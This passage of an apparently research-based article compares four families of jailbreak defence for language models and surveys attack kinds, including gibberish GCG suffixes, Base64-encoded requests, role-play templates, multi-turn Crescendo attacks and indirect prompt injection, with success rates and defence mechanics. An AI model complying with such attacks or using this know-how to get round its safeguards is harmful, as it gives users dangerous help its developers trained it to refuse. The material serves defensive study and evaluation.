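# Four families of jailbreak defence compared: anomaly detection, behavioural moderation, adversarial training and representation analysis

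## What a jailbreak is and where a defence can act

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers have worked on defences since. Most of these defences belong to one of four families. Anomaly detection looks for prompts that differ statistically from ordinary ones, and behavioural moderation judges the content of requests and answers. Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse attacks. Representation analysis uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt and producing an answer.

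### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting an altered version of a request that the model has learned to refuse. The paper's example is a request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. If the model misreads the altered prompt, for example by explaining bath bombs when the original request was about bombs, it has neither refused nor helped, and the paper classes the response separately. The paper does not grade the quality of answers, so a poor on-topic answer counts as a success in its figures.

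If a model answers a harmful request sent unaltered, no jailbreak has taken place, so a study needs to send the plain requests too in order to show that an attack made a difference. Of the 32 plain requests in Wei and colleagues' main set, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude v1.3 none. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) ran the same kind of control on 100 harmful goals, with repeated attempts. Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, gave harmful help on 58% of the goals within five plain attempts and on 98% within 80. Four attacks that use a second language model to write the prompts were also given 80 attempts, and all did worse than the plain requests. The best of them reached 91%, and without the control it would have looked like a powerful jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4 answered plain requests for only 9% of the goals within 80 attempts.

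In its jailbreak test, MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, scores a model on harmful prompts with and without a jailbreak attack, and calls the difference the resilience gap. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack than on their ordinary safety rating.

Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, in which the attacker is the person using the model. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. The user's request may be innocent, and the damage may be an action that breaks no rule about harmful content, such as sending private data to a stranger. Jailbreak tests are therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists injection. Gray Swan,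 an AI security company, measures injection separately in a tracker it launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that injected instructions compromised models within 15 attacks at rates ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Two other practices fall outside the definition. Someone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals without any special prompt. A user may also get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put this second practice outside the scope of its cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026, and it publishes its own system prompts.

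### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. They called the first "competing objectives". A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 22% of the 32 requests. When the opening was just "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%, which supports their explanation.

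The second weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, but mostly because it could not make sense of the input, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor help. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies with experiments on 11 models, found that in newer tests, too, a low success rate can mean that the model failed to carry out a disguised task rather than that it was safer. A guard model, which is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers, may also miss a request that the stronger model behind it can read. Wei and colleagues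 concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added lack of robustness as a third weakness. In this case, safety training covers the topic but with too few examples, so a small change to the prompt can make the model comply instead of refuse.

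Training against known attacks closes particular gaps but leaves others open. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the 2023 tests, including ones that worked on GPT-4, yet for each of the 32 requests at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded against it. Luo and Han found a similar pattern. Three famous personas from 2023 now do worse than asking plainly. Within five attempts, they obtained harmful help on 0% of goals from GPT-4o and at most 1% from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7% and 5% for the unaltered requests. But a template that disguises the request as part of another task still succeeded within 36 attempts on 98% of goals with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a reason to expect such gaps. It starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because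 the combination lies further from anything in the model's safety training.

The newest commercial systems vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every frontier model it tested, though for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks per model to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). However, FAR.AI tested only published techniques, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix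 It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The absence of successful attacks also can't be attributed to refusal training alone, since Claude Fable 5, at least, runs behind separate classifiers.

### Four kinds of attack

Whether a defence can detect an attack depends on three properties of the attack's text: whether it is fluent, whether it is a fixed string that gets reused, and whether a reader could see the harmful intent in it.

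| Kind of attack | Fluent text? | Fixed string? | Harmful intent visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | Usually | Yes, except for the request placed in it | Usually; some templates disguise it |
| Optimisation-based | Often not | Sometimes; a search can also produce a new string for each request | Usually, in the plain request beside the string |
| LLM-written | Yes | No | Partly; the rewriting often softens or reframes it |
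| Multi-turn | Yes | No | Seldom in one message; more clearly in the whole conversation |

A template-based attack places a harmful request in a readable frame, such as a role for the model to play or a format for the answer. A role-play template leaves the question about the stop sign in plain words. Other templates present the request as code to complete, which removes its original wording, or encode it, which removes its fluency as well.

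Optimisation-based attacks come from automated search over tokens. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the internal calculations of a model the attacker controls to find a suffix that makes an agreeable answer more likely. The suffix usually reads as gibberish. Attackers can then try it on models they do not control, though success rates have fallen over time. In Luo and Han's tests, GCG prompts succeeded on 99% of goals against GPT-3.5 within 15 attempts, on 15% against GPT-4o and on 2% against Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 5% of the plain requests. Attackers can also avoid gibberish. NIST notes that a search can include a limit on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, and some methods produce readable prompts from the start.

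In an LLM-written attack, one model drafts a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the first model revises its draft. The only access this requires is the ability to send the target messages. Each prompt is fluent and new, so a list of known attack strings is of little use. The rewritten request may include a story or a professional reason, but a careful reader can often still tell what the attacker wants. ReNeLLM, the most successful of the four such attacks in Luo and Han's comparison, achieved 87% of attack goals on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4 within 80 attempts, compared with 11% and 9% for plain requests.

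Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation. Hong and colleagues distinguish attacks that split the intent among individually harmless messages from attacks that become slightly more harmful with every turn. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, is of the second kind. It could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 article in Business Standard. If a check examines only one message at a time, there may be no single message it should block.

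The four kinds overlap in practice. A language model can write the turns of a multi-turn attack, and a search can start from a template. Hong and colleagues therefore give each method every label that fits.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the question about the stop sign in an encoding the model can read. The service first builds a longer text around the message. As Peláez-González and colleagues describe it, this text contains the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message, with special markers between them. Before the model runs, a defence can measure how unusual the text looks, pass it to a guard model, or reword it to try to break the attack. Blocking a prompt here means the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but the decision is based on the prompt alone, and a guard that cannot decode the message has very little information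 to use.

The model then converts the text into tokens and passes them through its layers, each of which computes a new set of activations. A small classifier called a probe can check these activations for signs of a harmful request. If the model can answer the encoded question, its activations should contain some trace of the meaning, however strange the prompt looks. Only experiments can show whether a probe can detect that trace reliably.

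The model then generates its answer one token at a time, processing each new token before it chooses the next. A check can run during generation and stop the answer partway. Deciding when to stop is difficult because the first sentence of a harmful answer may be harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes trained to treat such an opening as harmless until later words change its meaning, and combines them with external classifiers that read the text. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that run on the model's activations and can interrupt an answer and block the model's use of tools.

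When the answer is complete, a guard model can read it together with the request. A list of saws and bolt cutters is easy to recognise even if the request was not. That advantage disappears if the attacker also asks for an encoded answer, as Wei and colleagues did in their strongest version of the Base64 attack.

Before any of this happens, the provider can train the model, changing the weights that turn prompts into activations and activations into words. It can also review logs and close accounts after the conversation. Anthropic combines classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

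Where a defender can act depends on their access to the model. A company that runs its own model can place checks along the whole path, whereas a developer who rents the model through an online interface usually sees only prompts and answers. Someone who downloads open weights can leave out all external checks and write the first words of the model's answer, which commercial services normally prevent. The only defence against that person is whatever training has left in the weights, and further training can undo it.

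### Access and basic measures

An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers, while one with grey-box access also sees limited signals such as token probabilities. Black-box access is enough for many attacks, including single-turn jailbreaks, which require only the public prompt interface (MLCommons, 2026). An attacker may also know a good deal about the defence, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

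Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals or attempts on which an attack obtains harmful help. A judge, who may be a person or a model, decides which answers count as harmful help, and studies differ in how they count repeated attempts. *SoK*, a survey of guard systems (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the answer is harmful. It therefore also reports a guard pass rate, the share of attacks that the guard fails to flag. This rate can be high while the attack success rate is low, because the model may refuse a prompt that the guard missed.

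The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence blocks. Evaluations need to report it alongside the attack success rate, because a defence that blocked every input would stop every jailbreak. Anthropic calls this trade-off a safety margin. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company set a wider margin than for its earlier models and accepted that this would block more legitimate security work.

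## How the four families of defence are told apart

Most jailbreak defences can be told apart by what they observe, what they learned from, when they act, and whether they change the weights of the model they protect. Suppose an attacker sends the question about the stop sign followed by a suffix of gibberish. An anomaly detector reacts to the gibberish, and would react in the same way if the question were about gardening. A guard model used for behavioural moderation reacts to the question itself, with or without the suffix. Adversarial training uses similar suffixes to train the protected model to refuse the harmful questions that come with them, rather than adding a separate check. Representation analysis uses the activations that the whole text produces inside the model.

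| Family | What it observes | What it learned from | When it acts | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | How the prompt differs statistically from ordinary ones | Ordinary text, usually through a language model that scores the prompt | Usually before the model answers | No |
| Behavioural moderation | The content of the request, the answer or both | A written policy and examples labelled under it | Before, during or after the answer | No |
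| Adversarial training | Nothing separate; the model reads the prompt as usual | Attacks made against the model | Before release, with an effect on every later answer | Yes |
| Representation analysis | The model's activations | Activations from harmful and harmless text | While the model reads the prompt or writes the answer | No, if the defence only reads activations; yes, if it retrains the model through them |

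A defence's training data affects how it handles new attacks. A detector trained only on ordinary text needs no examples of attacks, but it doesn't learn which text is harmful. A model trained on attacks may or may not refuse kinds that weren't in its training data.

### Other ways of sorting defences

Most surveys sort defences by their place in the pipeline. Luo and Han use six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. Operators can use this scheme to decide where to install a defence and which ones can run in sequence, but it doesn't show what evidence each defence relies on. Their input guards include a perplexity filter, Prompt Guard, which Meta trained to spot attacks, and WildGuard, which looks for harmful requests. All three check the prompt before it reaches the model, yet they cut attack success by an average of 19%, 54% and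 80% respectively. Luo and Han counted a goal as reached if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeded, and averaged over five attacks on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They tested only combinations of defences on newer models, where Prompt Guard and WildGuard together cut attack success by 90% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 85% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, use five types: pre-filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, "intra-process" defences that act during generation, and post-filters. They also record how much computation each defence needs and when. Fine-tuning, which accounts for seven of the 20 defences they list, needs a lot of computation once, whereas a filter that runs the model several times needs a lot on every request. But their pre-filter type combines three of the four families, since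 it contains a perplexity filter, Llama Guard and a guard that uses hidden states (activations). Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, use a coarser classification with three layers, for perceiving the input, generating the answer and setting the model's parameters. An earlier survey that they describe had two levels, prompt and model.

Hong and colleagues instead classify defences by what they do with their evidence. Detection flags a prompt, an answer or an internal state, while mitigation changes something to make harm less likely. This distinction affects measurement because a detector has its own guard pass rate, while a retrained model produces only answers and no flags to count.

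One method may both detect and mitigate jailbreaks. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes steering vectors, which are directions in the model's activations associated with safe behaviour. A defender can detect a jailbreak by measuring how closely the current activations match such a direction, then mitigate it by adding the vector to push them back. A simple detector also becomes preventive when an operator blocks whatever it flags.

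Wang and colleagues avoid a single list and describe each guardrail along six dimensions:

- the stage at which it acts
- the technique, which may be a set of rules, a statistical model or a language model
- the amount of text it judges at once, from a token to a whole conversation
- whether it leaves the input alone or alters it
- whether it needs access to the protected model's internals
- whether it explains its decisions

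An operator worried about multi-turn attacks can use this scheme to find guards that examine whole conversations. Sorting defences into the four families does not show which ones do this. The technique dimension is less informative, because its "model-based" value groups together a perplexity threshold, a classifier trained on harmful text and a classifier trained on activations. The scheme also has no place for adversarial training, because Wang and colleagues define guardrails as defences that leave the model's weights unchanged.

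The three schemes that use stages often disagree about the same defence:

| Defence | Luo and Han | Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Input guard | Pre-filter | Pre-processing |
| Prompt Guard | Input guard | Not listed | Pre-processing |
| Llama Guard | Output guard | Pre-filter | Pre-processing and post-processing |
| SmoothLLM | Input modification | Post-filter | Post-processing |
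| Circuit breakers | Not tested | Fine-tuning | Intra-processing |

Some of these differences come from how a defence is run or implemented. Llama Guard can check a prompt alone or a prompt with its answer, and Luo and Han note that they tested several guards in only one of their possible roles. The original perplexity filter scores the user's prompt with an auxiliary model. The version that Hong and colleagues tested scores up to five candidate answers, returns the most probable one if it passes a threshold, and otherwise refuses, so they label it an output filter. Unlike the original, it would not detect a gibberish prompt that led to a fluent answer.

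### Hard cases

SmoothLLM is the defence that surveys have the most trouble placing. It runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defences into nearly the same four families, mistakenly lists it under adversarial training. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a wrapper that works around any model without retraining it. The paper argued that adversarial training required too much computation for large language models, and that a defender who can only send queries to a model cannot retrain it.

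The other disagreements about SmoothLLM are easier to defend, because the method both alters the prompt and inspects the answers. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) classes it as prevention, while Robey and colleagues wrote of detecting adversarial inputs. The four questions place it more clearly, with anomaly detection. SmoothLLM relies on the fact that suffixes found by automated search stop working when a few characters change, and that fragility is a property of the text, whatever its subject. The method also includes a crude form of moderation, because SmoothLLM has to classify each answer as harmful or not before it can count the votes. Wang and colleagues report that it uses a list of keywords for this.

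Meta's Prompt Guard and Llama Guard are both classifiers separate from the main model, and both can screen a prompt before that model runs, but they are trained to recognise different things. In Luo and Han's set-up, the pipeline rejects a prompt if Prompt Guard classes it as malicious, and rejects a conversation if Llama Guard assigns it to one of its hazard categories. Prompt Guard would not necessarily flag a plain request for help with a crime, since the request contains no attack, but it may well flag a harmless question inside a well-known role-play template.

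By that reasoning, Prompt Guard partly resembles anomaly detection, which also examines the form of a prompt. But a perplexity filter flags any improbable text, including unusual but innocent code, whereas Prompt Guard was trained on examples labelled as attacks and can recognise a fluent one. It fits behavioural moderation if the operator's policy treats an attempt to manipulate the model as a violation in itself. A comparison should still report the two guards separately, because a high score for Prompt Guard on jailbreak templates is not evidence that it can recognise harmful content.

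Circuit breakers combine training with representation analysis. The method retrains a model to redirect its activations when it begins to produce something harmful. Xu and colleagues classify it as fine-tuning, which is correct in that it changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues include it among their guardrails, which contradicts their own definition. Hong and colleagues call it direct model modification and separate it from ordinary safety fine-tuning.

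*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compares circuit breakers, which retrain the model, with a harmfulness probe. The paper calls the probe "representation reading" and the retraining "representation control". Both belong to representation analysis because they depend on a difference between harmful and harmless activations, although only the retraining changes the model. Circuit breakers are not adversarial training in the sense used here, because that family is defined by training on attacks made against the model. Some methods meet both definitions, such as ReFAT, which applies adversarial training to an internal feature connected with refusal.

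The harmfulness probe is also hard to place in a single family. It uses the model's activations, as representation analysis does, but the labels on its training texts may come from the same policy that a guard model enforces in behavioural moderation. In that case, both defences may miss a kind of harm that the policy omits. They may still fail on different disguised texts, because only the probe has access to the activations.

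Gradient-based detectors are a smaller exception to the definition. GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces in the model with those of known unsafe prompts. Gradients are not activations, but GradSafe needs the same access to the model as detectors that read activations, and Hong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both place it alongside them. Including it in the same family does little harm if comparisons state which signal each detector uses.

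### Labels rather than exclusive classes

The families are most useful as labels for the evidence behind a defence, and one defence can carry more than one label. Xu and colleagues instead classify each method by its dominant mechanism, which keeps the categories tidy and easy to count. Hong and colleagues allow several labels for both attacks and defences, because a single label would hide combinations.

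How a method is classified can affect conclusions about a whole group. When Hong and colleagues compared attacks on open-weight models, searches assisted by a language model appeared to have an advantage, but this reversed when they excluded one method, GPTFuzzer. They tested 20 attacks and only nine defences, so the results for a family of defences could depend even more on how one method is classified. For example, if SmoothLLM were counted as adversarial training, the average for that family would include results from a model that had not been retrained.

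Adversarial training fits this account less well than the other families because its name describes the training material and doesn't specify what the trained model responds to at run time. A model that refuses a harmful question with a gibberish suffix may have learned to recognise the harm in the question, or only to refuse gibberish. Either would produce the same refusals on familiar attacks, so researchers can tell which it is only by testing other inputs, such as the same question in fluent prose or the same suffix on a harmless question.

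### Defences outside the four families

Some defences use none of this evidence. A safety reminder adds the same instruction to every prompt, and in-context defence adds examples of refusals. In Luo and Han's tests on the two older models, these cut attack success by an average of 18% and 12% when used alone.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.7% of plain harmful requests without a reminder and 1.0% with one. This is an improvement in ordinary refusal but is little evidence about jailbreaks. The paper also tested attacks using 50 harmful requests. With in-context defence, GCG, which adds a gibberish suffix, succeeded on none of them, but AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts, succeeded on 66%, compared with 76% without a defence.

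Prompt Adversarial Tuning is another borderline case. It borrows the idea of adversarial training but stores the result in a fixed prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its place in the pipeline is that of a safety prompt.

Changes to decoding, the step in which the model chooses its next token, also fall outside the families. SafeDecoding uses a second model tuned for safety to shift that choice. Xu and colleagues group it with JBShield because both act during generation, but JBShield looks for jailbreaks in the activations, while SafeDecoding works on the probabilities of the next token. Ordinary safety training falls outside the families too. Several methods that Xu and colleagues list under fine-tuning, such as Constitutional AI, teach a model general standards of behaviour and do not depend on attacks made against it.

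Agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, need protection in places that the four families do not cover. Mia and colleagues sort defences by the part of the agent they protect, including its memory, plans, tools and messages to other agents. One of their examples, Progent, checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, so it can stop a forbidden action without determining whether a jailbreak caused it. A check on the final answer cannot undo a tool call that the agent has already made.

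Providers can also act against accounts, using a user's history across many conversations. None of Luo and Han's six stages includes this history. An attacker who tries hundreds of prompts may leave a suspicious record even if each prompt would pass inspection by itself. Luo and Han say that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations, which is one reason they left the most advanced commercial models out of their main tests. If a researcher's account is flagged between two runs of the same attack, the second run may be testing a different defence.

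## Anomaly detection: flagging prompts that look unusual

An anomaly detector needs some measure of how far a prompt departs from ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from a language model's predictions. The model reads the prompt one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a low probability, that token was surprising. Perplexity averages the surprise over the whole prompt:

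PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the scoring model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit of surprise is the nat. A token with a 1 in 20 chance adds about 3 nats, and one with a 1 in 8,100 chance adds about 9. A perplexity filter flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. The scoring model can be much smaller than the model it protects.

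Averaging surprisal over the whole prompt can hide an unusual suffix. Suppose a harmful request has 40 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens at 9 nats each that an automated search has added. The average is 5 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 148, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would not flag the prompt. If the same suffix followed 180 ordinary tokens instead of 40, the perplexity would fall to about 37.

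A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A ten-token window inside the suffix averages 9 nats and has a perplexity of about 8,100, so the filter flags it. But the window can't be much longer than the suffix. With a suffix of only five tokens, a ten-token window would average at most 6 nats, a perplexity of about 403, and the prompt would pass. Shorter windows catch shorter suffixes, but they also let a few odd words in a harmless prompt set off the filter.

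### The first tests

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of prompts. They ran GCG, the search method that adds gibberish suffixes, on 67 harmful goals and collected 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, even with the plain request included. But some of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts in the comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks.

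Many of those harmless prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is long because the suffix is added to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. On test data it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, counting every attempted attack whether or not it would have worked on a model. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

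Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters with five small chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so by design the filters let all of those requests through and could react only to what an attacker had added. The whole-prompt filter caught every GCG attack with four of the models and 99% with the fifth. The filter with ten-token windows caught every attack with all five.

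The filters also flagged harmless instructions. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary user requests, the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the scoring model. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping so many legitimate requests would be unacceptable for any service, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them. They also found it hard to produce suffixes with GCG that were both effective and low in perplexity, although later search methods have done better.

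### False alarms on code, mathematics and rare languages

Perplexity depends on the scoring model's training data. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity among harmless prompts that contained program code, mathematical expressions, non-English words, misspellings or irregular symbols, especially when the prompts were short. A model trained on little text in some language will assign low probability to ordinary sentences in that language, so a single threshold for all users would block a larger share of requests from its speakers than from English speakers.

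A single typing error can be enough to trigger a perplexity filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example with GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block the misspelled sentence. In a longer prompt, the same error would have less effect on the overall score, but a filter that scores the prompt in windows could still flag it.

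Operators have to choose their own threshold, using harmless traffic like theirs, rather than copy one that worked elsewhere. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2 has no fixed equivalent for another model. The type of traffic also matters. A filter that blocks 1% of English emails may block far more of the prompts sent to a coding assistant. Separate thresholds for code and for each language would help, but a lenient threshold for code would also let more gibberish through.

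### Altering the prompt and watching what changes

SmoothLLM, the majority-vote wrapper, works because small changes often break suffixes found by automated search, while an ordinary question is usually still understandable with a few wrong letters. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten.

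The method changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each of N copies of the prompt. It can insert random characters, replace scattered ones, or replace a continuous patch. The edits cover the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix might be. After the vote, the user receives one of the answers that match the majority. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of attack prompts with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, both figures fell below 1%. The defence also roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

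The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence works if at least half of the N copies fail, which has the probability

P(defence works) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.2 it works only 3.3% of the time, because a vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

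To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that the attack depends on a "k-unstable" suffix, meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. Suppose the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are the suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters of the prompt at random, ten of them will be in the suffix on average. If six changes are enough to break the attack, most copies will be harmless and the vote will nearly always be correct.

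In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate of real suffixes declined gradually as they changed more characters, without dropping to zero. The curve they fitted for GCG on Llama 2 falls to about 4% after six random replacements and levels off at 1.3%. They proposed a weaker condition, under which an altered copy may still succeed with a probability of at most ε once k characters have changed. This gives a more believable guarantee, but ε has to be measured for each model and attack, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured it only for two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

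SmoothLLM needs N answers for every prompt, and the edits also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each. One variant uses the altered copies only for the vote and, if the vote finds no jailbreak, answers the original prompt. It restored normal performance on a test of instruction following but still needed the extra computation.

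*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random edits with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, and leaves the vote unchanged. Rewriting damages ordinary requests less than random characters do, and a paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce a gibberish suffix. Semantic smoothing has no formal guarantee.

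### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check removes parts of the prompt and checks what remains for a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version, which handles adversarial suffixes. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then deletes the last token and runs the filter again, repeating this until it has removed d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

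Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request and d is 20. After 15 deletions, the filter checks exactly the original request. If it would have flagged that request alone, it must flag the attacked prompt, whatever the gibberish was. The guarantee therefore requires that the added text is no longer than d tokens and that the filter flags the bare request. Kumar and colleagues could measure the guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attack. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the job flagged all of its 120 test requests.

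The deletions matter because the filter can itself be attacked. When Kumar and colleagues used GCG to attack the small classifier, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero. But each extra version the filter checks is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With d set at 20, the Llama 2 filter passed 97% of harmless prompts and the classifier passed 98%.

Covering other positions takes more computation. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of deletions. With the small classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. In the suffix case, checking a random 30% of the versions took under 0.03 seconds and still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but the guarantee no longer held.

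Erase-and-check belongs partly to behavioural moderation, since its filter classifies text as harmful or harmless. It is also connected to anomaly detection because it deletes parts of the prompt, on the assumption that an attack is a removable piece added to a plain request.

### Gradient Cuff

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures how the protected model's tendency to refuse changes when a prompt is altered slightly. A model may refuse a harmful prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so the paper defines a prompt's "refusal loss" as the probability that the model does not refuse it. The method estimates this probability by sampling several answers and searching them for typical refusal phrases. If the model refuses three times out of ten, the estimate is 0.7.

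The method first rejects any prompt with an estimate below 0.5, since the model refuses that prompt more often than not. For each remaining prompt, it makes small random changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and samples new answers. It uses the differences to estimate the gradient of the refusal loss, which measures how steeply the tendency to refuse changes nearby. Hu and colleagues found steeper changes around jailbreaks than around ordinary requests, so the method rejects prompts whose gradient exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using only harmless prompts, to keep false alarms within a chosen limit such as 5%.

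Unlike a perplexity filter, Gradient Cuff can react to a fluent prompt if the model is close to refusing it. Hu and colleagues tested it on Vicuna with six attacks, including GCG, two attacks written by language models, and requests in Base64 or translated into other languages. Average attack success over 100 harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 25.7%. However, a jailbreak that the model answers confidently may produce no steep change to detect. The method also needs a lot of computation. It samples ten answers for the prompt and ten for each of ten altered versions, or 110 in total, although running them in parallel reduces the delay. The defender also needs access to the model's embeddings, which rules out most models rented through an online interface.

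### The August 2026 audit

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and from attacks that leave gibberish in the prompt. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences against fluent attacks on newer models. They ran six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, without a provider's moderation. Their 100 single-turn jailbreaks came from more than 40 public sources and used techniques such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. Before collecting 13,800 evaluation records, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what would happen if fluent attacks broke it. A Llama Guard model judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

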